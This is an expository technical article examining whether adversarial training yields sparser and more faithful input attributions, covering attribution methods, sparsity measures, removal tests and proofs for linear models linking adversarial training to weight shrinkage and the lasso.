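# Whether adversarially robust models give sparse and faithful input attributions

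## Attributions, adversarial training, and how sparsity and faithfulness are measured

An input attribution is a vector of scores, one for each feature of an input, and each score states how much that feature contributed to a model's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the scores drawn as a picture make a saliency map. Adversarial training means training a model on examples altered slightly to make it perform as badly as possible. Researchers devised it to defend against attackers, not to explain models, but models trained this way often have attributions in which a few features carry most of the score. Whether these attributions really are sparser and whether they correctly describe what the models use are largely separate questions.

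*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares the saliency maps of two networks that both correctly label the same image "bird". The adversarially trained network has a much sparser map than the one with ordinary ("natural") training on unaltered images. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar contrast between noisy maps from natural training and sparse maps from adversarial training, using ResNet50, a standard image network, on the large photograph collection ImageNet. A map could be sparse because the network relies on fewer pixels or because the attribution method leaves out pixels that the network does rely on, and it would look the same in both cases.

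### Input gradients, Integrated Gradients and other attributions

Write $F(x)$ for the score that a model gives to one class when its input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. The simplest attribution is the input gradient,

$$\nabla F(x) = \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_d}\right),$$

whose $i$-th entry is the rate at which the class score changes when feature $i$ changes a little and everything else stays put. For a linear model these entries are simply the model's weights. A deep network is not linear, so its gradient holds only in the immediate neighbourhood of $x$, and that can mislead badly. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient-based methods, use the one-feature function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ to show how. At $x = 2$ the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, because the function has gone flat. But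 at $x = 0$ the output is 0, so the feature plainly produced all of it.

Integrated Gradients (IG) deals with this by comparing the input with a baseline $u$, often an all-black image, and averaging the gradient along the straight line between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, u) = (x_i - u_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(u + \alpha(x-u)\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

In the example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the displacement is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$. IG scores always add up to $F(x) - F(u)$, a property called completeness. But completeness constrains only the total, so a feature's score may not match the change in output from removing that feature.

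The other method that Chalasani and colleagues apply is DeepSHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation on the input with its activation on a baseline and passes the differences back, layer by layer, to the input features. Experiments on robust models also use several other methods. Gradient-times-input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the feature's own value. SmoothGrad averages the maps for many noisy copies of the input. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer, so its maps show coarse regions instead of single pixels.

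Attributions depend on the choice of method and on choices within the method. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution method is free of assumptions. For IG, the obvious assumptions are the baseline and the path. An all-black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, because $x_i - u_i = 0$, however much the model depends on that pixel being black. A mostly black image therefore has a fairly sparse IG map even without any change to the model. The survey also reports that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Given this much disagreement, a gain in sparsity under IG does not guarantee a gain under DeepSHAP or SmoothGrad, so each needs its own measurement.

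### Adversarial training and the attacker's budget

Natural training looks for model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $\mathcal{L}(x, y; \theta)$ small over examples $x$ with labels $y$. Adversarial training puts a worst case inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by picking the change $\delta$ within the budget $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by adjusting the parameters to lower the loss on the altered example. Deep networks have no formula for the inner maximum, so practitioners approximate it, usually by projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point within the budget and repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, pulling the result back inside the budget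 if it has left. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Chalasani and colleagues took 40 such steps of size 0.01 for a budget of 0.3. They trained the adversarially trained model for 100,000 updates and the natural model for 25,000.

How large a budget is depends on the scale of the features. MNIST pixels conventionally run from 0 to 1, so 0.3 is nearly a third of the way from black to white. The same group used a budget of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but the pixel values there ran from 0 to 255, so the permitted change was tiny.

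A budget also needs a norm, the rule for measuring the size of $\delta$. The ℓ∞-norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry, the ℓ2-norm is its Euclidean length, and the ℓ1-norm is the sum of its absolute entries. Under an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker can change every entry of the image by $\varepsilon$ at once. Under an ℓ2 budget of $\varepsilon$, the attacker can change one entry by $\varepsilon$, or all $d$ entries by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$ each. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 entries, that is about $\varepsilon/388$ per entry. Two papers that both report "ε = 1" may therefore describe very different attacks if they use different norms.

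The norm also decides which property of the gradient the attacker can exploit. Suppose a model is linear near some input, with gradient (3, −4), and the attacker wants to push its output up. With an ℓ∞ budget the attacker raises the first feature by $\varepsilon$, lowers the second by $\varepsilon$, and gains $7\varepsilon$. With an ℓ2 budget the best move is along the gradient itself, for a gain of $5\varepsilon$. With an ℓ1 budget the attacker spends everything on the second feature and gains $4\varepsilon$. The numbers 7, 5 and 4 are the ℓ1-, ℓ2- and ℓ∞-norms of the gradient. Mathematicians describe this pairing with the dual norm,

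$$\|g\|_\star = \sup_{\|\delta\| \le 1} \langle g, \delta\rangle ,$$

the largest effect that a change of size one can have on a linear function with gradient $g$. ℓ1 is dual to ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is dual to itself. Most work on adversarial training uses ℓ∞ attacks, so the ℓ1-norm of the gradient is the quantity that the training holds down, at least approximately and for small budgets.

### How to put a number on sparsity

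Chalasani and colleagues measure sparsity with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. Take the absolute values of the $d$ scores and sort them from smallest to largest, $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(d)}$. Then

$$G(v) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1}\left(\frac{d - k + \tfrac12}{d}\right).$$

The index is 1 minus twice a weighted sum of each score's share of the total, with larger weights on smaller scores. With four scores, the weights are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, from the smallest score to the largest. For (1, 1, 2, 4), the shares are 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.34375, and the index is 1 − 2 × 0.34375 = 0.3125. The index is 0 when all four scores are equal and 0.75 when only one is non-zero, as in (0, 0, 0, 4).

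The supplement to Chalasani and colleagues' paper gives this last value as 1.0 for a vector with one non-zero entry, but their formula gives $1 - 1/d$. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, the difference is about a thousandth, which is too small to matter.

The main alternatives are Hoyer sparsity and a simple count. Hoyer sparsity is $(\sqrt{d} - \|v\|_1/\|v\|_2)/(\sqrt{d} - 1)$, which runs from 0 for equal scores to 1 for a single non-zero score. Thresholded sparsity is the share of entries below some cut-off. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the measures compare like this:

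| Scores | Gini index | Hoyer sparsity | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| (1, 1, 2, 4) | 0.3125 | 0.294 | 0% |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.3125 | 0.294 | 100% |
| (0, 0, 0, 4) | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |

Dividing (1, 1, 2, 4) by ten gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4). The Gini index and Hoyer sparsity stay the same because the relative sizes of the entries have not changed. But the share of entries below the fixed cut-off rises from 0% to 100%, so by that measure this vector is sparser than one with a single non-zero entry. This is a serious problem for robust models because adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to its inputs. Lunk and colleagues find that it systematically lowers the average ℓ1-norm of the input gradients. If all the gradients shrink, more of them fall below any fixed cut-off, whether or not the attribution has become more concentrated. A cut-off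 set as a fraction of each map's largest score avoids the problem.

The ℓ1-norm alone has a related defect because vectors with different sparsity can have the same norm. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) gives the example of (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 4), which both sum to 9, although the second spreads its weight more evenly. A fall in the ℓ1-norm of the gradient is therefore evidence that gradients got smaller, but it is evidence of sparsity only alongside a measure that ignores overall size. Lunk and colleagues also report one such measure, Hoyer sparsity.

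Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six properties, four of them from the economics of inequality. Moving some score from a larger entry to a smaller one, or adding the same amount to every entry, should lower sparsity. Multiplying every entry by a constant, or joining a vector to an exact copy of itself, should leave sparsity unchanged. Letting one entry grow without limit, or appending zeros, should raise it. Only the Gini index has all six properties. Hoyer sparsity lacks only the copying property, which matters only when comparing vectors of different lengths, so either measure is suitable for comparing two models on the same images.

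Adding zeros to a set of attributions raises its Gini index, and IG with a black baseline gives every black pixel zero attribution. MNIST images are mostly black, so even a naturally trained model's IG maps have a high Gini index on them. For this reason, Chalasani and colleagues report the improvement, which is the average index for the adversarially trained model minus the average for the naturally trained one over the same test images. Both averages may be high even if the improvement is 0.06.

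The Gini index also does not depend on where the scores lie, so randomly rearranging a map's pixels leaves it unchanged. A map with its whole score on a bird's head is as sparse as one with the same scores scattered over the sky. The index is computed from the scores alone, without the model, so a map that assigns the entire score to one arbitrary pixel has the highest possible sparsity.

### Faithfulness, prediction of the label, and plausibility

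An explanation can accurately reflect the model, the task, or what a person would have pointed to, and writers on this subject do not always say which kind of accuracy they mean.

Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution describes the model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note that most authors define it informally, much like Jacovi and Goldberg, who say that the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. Madsen and colleagues instead propose two testable conditions. The first, agreement, requires the attribution's scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the input. The second, validity, requires the intervention to produce the kind of inputs that the model's training covered. The paper is about language models, but both conditions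 also apply to images, and validity is the harder one to meet.

An attribution is accurate about the task if it highlights the features that predict the label. Chalasani and colleagues favor sparse attributions on these grounds, saying that only features "truly predictive" of the output should have significant scores and that weakly relevant ones should have negligible scores. In their theory, a feature's strength is its average association with the correct label, $\mathbb{E}[y x_i]$ for labels $y = \pm 1$, which depends on the data and not on any model. Accuracy about the task can therefore conflict with accuracy about the model. For example, a bird classifier might rely very slightly on each of several thousand background pixels, all weakly associated with birds. A faithful attribution for it would be diffuse. Removing the small scores would make the attribution sparser and bring it closer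 to the features that best predict the label, but it would then misrepresent the classifier.

Plausibility is the degree to which an attribution matches what a person expects to matter. Nielsen and colleagues warn that judging maps by eye may measure how humans recognise the object rather than how the network did. They see a particular risk in gradient-times-input and IG, which multiply by the input, so the image itself can appear in the map. Guided backpropagation is a worse case. Its maps are comparatively easy to read, but Adebayo and colleagues, whose work the tutorial describes, replaced a trained network's learned parameters with random numbers and found the method insensitive to the parameters in the layers nearest the output. The readability of its maps therefore had little to do with what those layers had learned.

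The tutorial reports that the maps of adversarially trained networks look better aligned with human perception. This is a finding about plausibility, and faithfulness would have to be tested on the model.

### Removal tests

Experimenters have no correct attribution to check against, since knowing it would require already knowing how the network reaches its decisions. Instead, they usually test faithfulness by removing features and measuring how the model's output changes. In a deletion test, they rank the pixels by attribution, replace them with black or an average colour, starting with the highest-ranked, and record the output as they go. If the attribution is faithful, the output should drop fast, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in order of attribution, so a large area is good. Some experimenters also delete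 the lowest-ranked pixels first, in which case the output should stay high until many pixels are gone.

Suppose a toy model outputs $4a + 2b + c + d$, where all four features equal 1 and removing a feature sets it to 0. The output starts at 8. Removing the features in the correct order, largest coefficient first, lowers it to 4, 2, 1 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.34 of the maximum. The reverse order gives 7, 6, 4 and 0, with an area of 0.66. Starting with no features and inserting them in the correct order gives 4, 6, 7 and 8. The area is again 0.66, but for insertion a high area is good.

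Masking pixels is a less reliable test on real networks, because a photograph with black holes in it resembles nothing in the training data. The output may fall because the holes create sharp edges that disrupt the prediction, which is a failure of what Madsen and colleagues call validity. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) addresses this problem by computing attributions for the training and test images, masking the top-ranked share of pixels in each, training a new network on the masked images, and measuring its accuracy. Since the new network was trained on masked images, a drop in accuracy should mean that the masked pixels held information it could not get elsewhere. ROAR takes a lot of computation, and Nielsen and colleagues observe that it evaluates an attribution method over a whole dataset but doesn't check the explanation of any single image.

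ROAR also measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one whose attributions it is evaluating. If the original network relied on a bird's beak and the retrained one can identify the bird by its feet, removing the beak barely lowers accuracy, and a perfectly faithful attribution scores poorly. ROAR therefore tests whether an attribution finds the pixels that predict the label more than whether it describes a given model.

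ROAD, short for Remove and Debias, keeps the original network and improves how removed pixels are filled in. Because it needs no retraining, it takes far less computation than ROAR. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours, solving for all the removed pixels together so that gaps fill in smoothly from their edges, and then adds a little random noise. This avoids hard-edged holes and makes the outline of the mask much harder for a network to detect.

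### Comparing two models

Most of these tests were designed to compare attribution methods on one fixed model. The claim about adversarial training instead compares one method across two models, because adversarial training changes the model being explained. The sparser bird map may accurately describe a network that depends on fewer pixels, while the diffuse map describes just as accurately a network that depends on many. In that case the attributions have not become more faithful. Chalasani and colleagues in effect accept the change of model, since they present adversarial training as a tool for producing more explainable models. They cite Ilyas and colleagues for the view that one cannot pursue faithful, humanly meaningful explanations separately from how the model is trained. Equal accuracy does not show that the two networks work alike. Madsen and colleagues cite research in which models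 of indistinguishable accuracy had contradictory attributions for the same input.

Removal tests can therefore favor a more concentrated attribution even when it is no more accurate. The earlier toy model, $4a + 2b + c + d$, and the model $2a + 2b + 2c + 2d$ both output 8 when every feature is 1, and their attributions, (4, 2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 2), are both exactly right. Deleting features one at a time takes the second model's output to 6, 4, 2 and 0, and no other ordering would lower it faster. The area under the deletion curve is 0.5 for the second model and 0.34 for the first, so the first gets the better score. A robust network that beats a natural one on deletion may do so only because its attributions are sparser, which a sparsity measure already captures. A fairer comparison would measure, for each network separately, how close its attribution comes to the best possible deletion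 score on that network.

Whether changing the model helps depends on who wants the explanation. A bank that has not yet chosen a loan model could reasonably pick a robust one because its decisions rest on fewer factors, provided the attributions for that model are faithful. An applicant whom the bank's existing model has already refused needs an attribution for that model, because a cleaner one from a retrained replacement would not explain the refusal.

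## One-layer models: a proof that adversarial training shrinks weak features

The effect of adversarial training on attributions is easiest to follow in a one-layer model such as logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Each feature has one weight, so anyone can see which features the model uses and check an attribution against them. For such models, Chalasani and colleagues proved that adversarial training tends to shrink the weights of features only weakly associated with the label. They also derived an exact formula for IG and showed that adversarial training is equivalent to natural training with a penalty on unstable attributions.

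### The worst perturbation and its loss

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the model predict the sign of the score $\langle w, x\rangle = \sum_i w_i x_i$. The margin, $y\langle w, x\rangle$, is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with the model's confidence. The theory covers any loss $g(-y\langle w, x\rangle)$ where $g$ is convex and never decreases, such as the logistic loss, $g(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$, and the hinge loss, $g(z) = \max(0, 1+z)$.

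An attacker who may change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$ wants the margin as low as possible. A change $\delta$ adds $\sum_i y w_i \delta_i$ to the margin, and each term of that sum involves only one feature, so the attacker can deal with the features one at a time. The lowest possible value of $y w_i \delta_i$ is $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, at $\delta_i = -y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,\varepsilon$. For the whole input this gives

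$$\delta^* = -y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L}(x + \delta^*, y; w) = g\bigl(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\langle w, x\rangle\bigr).$$

With weights (2, 0.5, 0.1) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker lowers the margin of every example by 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.26. The inner maximum of adversarial training can be computed exactly here, unlike in a deep network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already derived this loss for logistic regression and noted that it resembles ℓ1 regularization, the standard statistical method for getting sparse weights.

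### How one training step changes the weights

Stochastic gradient descent draws an example, replaces it with its worst-case version and moves each weight so as to lower the loss. With a learning rate of one, the change in weight $i$ is

$$\Delta w_i = g'\bigl(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\langle w, x\rangle\bigr)\,\bigl(y x_i - \mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,\varepsilon\bigr).$$

The factor $g'$ is never negative. Under the logistic loss, it is close to 1 for examples the model gets badly wrong and close to 0 for those it confidently gets right. Inside the second bracket, $y x_i$ moves the weight towards agreement with the label, while the other term moves it towards zero by the same $\varepsilon$ for every feature, useful or not.

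To compare the two, Chalasani and colleagues first shift each feature so that its averages in the two classes are equally far from zero, on opposite sides. The feature's strength is $a_i = \mathbb{E}(y x_i)$, which is half the gap between the class averages. A feature that averages 0.7 in the positive class and 0.5 in the negative class has a strength of 0.1.

Their Theorem 3.1 applies to a group $S$ of features that are independent of all the other features once the label is known. Define the group's average aligned strength as

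$$a_S^w = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w_i a_i}{\sum_{i \in S} |w_i|},$$

in which a feature counts positively if its weight has the right sign and negatively if it has the wrong one. Define $\overline{\Delta}_S^w$ in the same way from the expected changes in the weights, so that a negative value means that the group's weights shrink overall. Writing $\overline{g'}$ for the average of $g'$ over the data, the theorem is

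$$\overline{\Delta}_S^w \le \overline{g'}\,\bigl(a_S^w - \varepsilon\bigr)$$

whenever at least one weight in the group is non-zero, with equality in the limit as the group's weights approach zero.

The proof for a single feature with a positive weight starts from the expected change, which is the average of $Z g'$, where $Z = y x_i - \varepsilon$. A larger $Z$ means a larger margin, and $g'$ never increases as the margin grows. High values of $Z$ therefore go with low values of $g'$, so the average of their product is at most the product of their averages. The average of $Z$ is $a_i - \varepsilon$, which gives the bound. Without the independence condition, an example with a large $Z$ might still be hard because of another feature, and $g'$ could then be large too.

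Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and three features with strengths 0.5, 0.08 and 0.02, all with positive weights and all independent of one another given the label. The theorem then applies to each of them separately. In units of $\overline{g'}$, the upper bounds on the expected change are:

| Strength | Natural training (ε = 0) | Adversarial training (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
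| 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.08 |

Under adversarial training, the two weak weights must shrink on average because the upper bounds on their expected changes are negative. The bound for the strong feature is positive, so its weight can grow but doesn't have to. The bound is exact near zero, so a small weight on the strong feature does grow, but for a large weight the true change may be well below the bound and can even be negative. Under natural training, none of the bounds is negative, and all three weights grow if they start close to zero. If the strong feature's weight were wrongly negative, the bound would be −0.5 under natural training and −0.6 under adversarial training, so adversarial training also increases the pressure on weights with the wrong sign.

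When a weight is exactly zero, however, its expected change is $\overline{g'} a_i$, with no $\varepsilon$ term. Even the weight on the feature with strength 0.02 therefore moves off zero, and the next step pushes it back. With a fixed learning rate, the weight on a weak feature would hover around zero without settling there. This barely changes the Gini index, but someone counting exact zeros might find none.

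### What the weights imply for Integrated Gradients

To get from weights to attributions, suppose the model's output is $F(x) = A(\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $A$ is a smooth function such as the sigmoid that turns a score into a probability. The derivative of $F$ with respect to feature $i$ is $w_i A'(\langle w, x\rangle)$. At any point on the line from the baseline $u$ to the input $x$, the factor $A'$ is the same for every feature, so averaging along the line also multiplies every weight by the same number. The IG scores are therefore proportional to $w_i(x_i - u_i)$. Completeness settles the scale:

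$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, u) = \bigl[F(x) - F(u)\bigr]\,\frac{(x_i - u_i)\,w_i}{\langle x - u, w\rangle}.$$

Suppose the displacement $x - u$ is (1, 1, 1) and the weights are (2, 0.5, 0.1). By Lemma 4.1, the three features receive 77%, 19% and 4% of the total attribution, and the Gini index is 0.49. If training reduces the weights to (2, 0, 0), the first feature receives all of it and the index rises to 0.67, the highest value possible with three features.

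Chalasani and colleagues conclude that a sparse weight vector gives a sparse IG vector. This holds when the small weights reach zero, because a zero weight gives a zero score on every input, but it can fail if the weights only shrink. For example, if two features have displacements of 0.05 and 1, weights of 2 and 0.5 give scores of 0.1 and 0.5, with a Gini index of 0.33. Shrinking the second weight to 0.1 makes the weights sparser, but both scores are then 0.1 and the index falls to 0. The theory therefore supports a claim about typical inputs more than a claim about every input.

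IG is faithful in this setting, so sparse attributions are faithful too. Resetting feature $i$ to its baseline lowers the score $\langle w, x\rangle$ by exactly $w_i(x_i - u_i)$, regardless of the other features' values. If the output rises with the score, deleting features in descending order of IG score lowers the output at least as fast as any other order. When adversarial training removes a weight, that feature's attribution drops to zero only because the model no longer uses the feature. But the naturally trained model's diffuse attribution is just as exact, so adversarial training makes attributions sparser here without making them more faithful.

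### Stable attributions and adversarial training

An attribution would be of little use if an imperceptible change to the input rearranged it. One could try to prevent this by training naturally and adding a penalty for attributions that vary near each training example. Theorem 5.1 shows that, for one-layer models, a particular penalty of this kind reproduces adversarial training exactly:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y; w) + \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \bigl\|\mathrm{IG}^{\mathcal{L}}(x, x')\bigr\|_1 = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y; w).$$

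Here $\mathrm{IG}^{\mathcal{L}}(x, x')$ attributes the difference in loss between an input and a neighbour $x'$ to the individual features.

For the proof, let $z = -y\langle w, x\rangle$, so that the ordinary loss is $g(z)$. Moving from $x$ to $x' = x + \Delta$ changes $z$ by $t = -y\langle w, \Delta\rangle$. By Lemma 4.1, the absolute IG scores add up to

$$\left|\frac{g(z + t) - g(z)}{t}\right| \sum_i |w_i \Delta_i| .$$

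The fraction is the slope of the line between two points on the graph of $g$. Because $g$ is convex, the slope is largest when $t$ is largest, and the budget limits $t$ to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The sum is also at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Both reach their maximum at the same neighbour, $\Delta = -y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)\,\varepsilon$, which is the attacker's perturbation. The sum then cancels the denominator and leaves $g(z + \varepsilon\|w\|_1) - g(z)$. Adding the ordinary loss $g(z)$ gives the adversarial loss.

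With the hinge loss, weights (2, 0.5, 0.1), $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.5, the ordinary loss is 0.5. The IG scores for the worst neighbour are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01, which add up to 0.26, so the adversarial loss is 0.5 + 0.26 = 0.76.

Unlike Theorem 3.1, this result is an exact identity for every example and every set of weights, and it needs no assumption about the data. Its weak point is the definition of stability. The natural definition would hold the baseline $u$ fixed and measure the change in the explanation of the model's output, $\mathrm{IG}^F(x', u) - \mathrm{IG}^F(x, u)$. Chalasani and colleagues make two replacements, on the intuition that the results are "not too different". They replace the output with the loss, and the difference between two attributions with a single attribution from one input to the other. If the output is the plain score $\langle w, x\rangle$, the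 second replacement is exact, because both expressions equal $w_i(x'_i - x_i)$. If a sigmoid is applied to the score, they differ, and the paper does not bound the difference.

### One step, independent features and individual strengths

Theorem 3.1 describes the expected effect of one training step from given weights. Chalasani and colleagues say they would have preferred to characterise the weights at the end of training, but found this too hard. Applying the theorem step after step suggests where training ends up but does not prove it. Chalasani and colleagues also note that $\overline{g'}$ falls as the model improves, so the shrinkage is strongest early on.

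For one simple kind of data, the end point of adversarial training is known. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) studies two classes of Gaussian data with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and independent noise of equal variance in every feature. The best linear classifier under ℓ∞ attack has weights obtained by soft-thresholding $\mu$ at $\varepsilon$, which reduces the size of each entry by $\varepsilon$ and sets entries smaller than $\varepsilon$ to zero. In this model $\mu$ is the vector of strengths, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, strengths of (0.5, 0.08, 0.02) give weights proportional to (0.4, 0, 0). The weights of the two weak features are exactly zero, which agrees with the theorem's one-step prediction.

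Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation*, studied the final weights in a wider family of models, including linear and logistic regression, as the number of training examples $n$ grows. They found that ℓ∞ adversarial training can give an irrelevant feature a weight of exactly zero, but only if the budget shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Training against ℓ2 attacks does not have this effect. Even with the right budget, the probability of keeping exactly the relevant features does not approach 1 as $n$ grows, so Xie and Huo propose a two-step method that uses ordinary estimates of the weights to set a separate budget for each feature. They also judge success differently from Chalasani and colleagues. A fixed budget of 0.1 removes features with a strength of 0.08 however much data there is, and a statistician would call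 that bias, since those features do predict the label.

This bias can greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary data. Suppose that, besides the feature of strength 0.5, there are 1,000 features of strength 0.08, all independent with noise of standard deviation 1. The strong feature alone classifies 69% of examples correctly. The 1,000 weak ones together classify more than 99% correctly, because their noise largely averages out. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the soft-thresholded classifier discards all the weak features, so its accuracy is only 69%. Discarding them protects against an attacker who could reverse the average contribution of each one and push their joint accuracy below chance. The resulting attribution is as sparse as possible and entirely faithful, but the model misclassifies 31% of ordinary examples when it could misclassify less than 1%.

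When features depend on one another, a feature's strength poorly predicts even whether adversarial training will remove it. Let the first feature be $0.5y + n$ and the second be $n$, where $n$ is noise common to both. The second feature has zero strength, but subtracting it from the first gives $0.5y$, which is a perfect classifier. With weights (1, −1) the margin is always 0.5, and an attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can lower it only to 0.3. If the noise is large, the first feature alone classifies less well, so adversarial training keeps a sizeable weight on the second feature even though it has no association with the label. Theorem 3.1 does not cover the second feature by itself, because the common noise violates the independence condition, but it does cover the pair as a group, whose aligned strength of 0.25 exceeds $\varepsilon$.

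One alternative to adversarial training is to delete weakly correlated features and then train without attacks. Chalasani and colleagues object mainly on practical grounds, for instance that one would have to rebuild the input pipeline for every cut-off. A better objection is that the filter would delete the second feature in this example, which adversarial training would keep.

The theorem generally gives less information about individual features when the group is larger. The set of all features automatically satisfies the independence condition because nothing lies outside it, but the bound then applies only to the total weight, so some weak features could grow while others shrink. Single-pixel groups are unrealistic for images because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. For problems with three or more classes, the paper's supplement has a partial version of the theorem that requires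 all features to be conditionally independent and assumes that no feature takes values in a narrow band just above $\varepsilon$. None of these results covers networks with hidden layers.

### Adversarial training and the lasso

Statisticians have long had a way to obtain sparse weights. The lasso fits a linear regression while adding $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the average squared error. The ℓ1-norm also appears in the adversarial loss, which raises the question of whether adversarial training is the lasso under another name. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared the two directly. With an ℓ∞ attack the adversarial objective for regression is

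$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(|y_i - \langle w, x_i\rangle| + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\bigr)^2,$$

so the penalty sits inside the square. Multiplying out gives the usual squared error, plus $2\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ times the average absolute error, plus $\varepsilon^2\|w\|_1^2$. For a small budget this is close to a lasso whose $\lambda$ is proportional to the model's current error.

On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, Ribeiro and colleagues plotted every coefficient as the penalty or the budget varied, and the two methods produced almost indistinguishable curves. Both set coefficients to zero one after another. They prove that the solutions coincide, for a suitable $\lambda$, when the outputs are positive, the features have mean zero and the weights are not too large. They also show that the solutions match approximately when the features are distributed symmetrically around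 zero.

They also show that adversarial training removes every feature exactly when $\varepsilon$ is at least the largest value of $|\sum_i x_{ij} y_i| / \sum_i |y_i|$ over the features $j$. If the outputs are labels of $\pm 1$, this ratio is the strength of feature $j$ measured on the training data. So for squared error, the same comparison of strength with $\varepsilon$ determines whether every feature is removed at the final optimum, without an independence assumption. However, this result doesn't establish which features are removed first.

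The methods differ most when there are more features than examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, noise included. When the budget $\varepsilon$ is below a certain threshold, adversarial training picks the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest ℓ1-norm, while the lasso reaches that solution only in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero. In a simulation with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error under adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold. Adversarial training is also easier to tune, because a suitable $\varepsilon$, unlike a suitable $\lambda$, does not depend on how noisy the outputs are.

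In classification, whether the penalty is inside or outside the loss affects which features the model keeps. Adding $\lambda\|w\|_1$ outside the loss turns the bound on a positive weight's expected change into $\overline{g'} a_i - \lambda$, so the weight must shrink in expectation if its feature's strength $a_i$ is below $\lambda/\overline{g'}$. This threshold rises as the model improves and $\overline{g'}$ falls. With $\lambda = 0.05$, it is 0.1 when $\overline{g'}$ is 0.5 but 1.0 when $\overline{g'}$ is 0.05, at which point even the weight on the feature of strength 0.5 must shrink. In adversarial training the penalty is inside the loss, so $\overline{g'}$ multiplies both terms and the threshold stays at $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly observed that the adversarial penalty can fade once predictions are confident, whereas an ℓ1 penalty outside the loss never does. *Adversarial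 Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) qualifies this by pointing out that the loss is nearly linear for much of training, and during that time a penalty inside it acts as if it were outside. That may be why Chalasani and colleagues found the two methods almost equally good at producing sparse attributions for logistic regression.

The lasso is also a form of robust training, but against a different attacker. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, considered an attacker who can change each feature by at most $c$, measured in the ℓ2-norm across the whole dataset. The attacker does the most damage by changing each feature in proportion to the model's errors, which adds exactly $c\|w\|_1$ to the norm of the errors. In ℓ∞ adversarial training, the attacker has a separate limit for each example, and so cannot make smaller changes to some examples in order to make larger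 ones where they would do more damage.

Their analysis gives an intuitive reason for sparsity. A feature gets zero weight if the attacker could make it irrelevant. More precisely, this happens if the feature lies within $c$ of being uncorrelated with the target and with every combination of the target and the features that the model keeps. The requirement about the kept features, which Theorem 3.1 handles through its independence condition, rules out the earlier example of two features with common noise.

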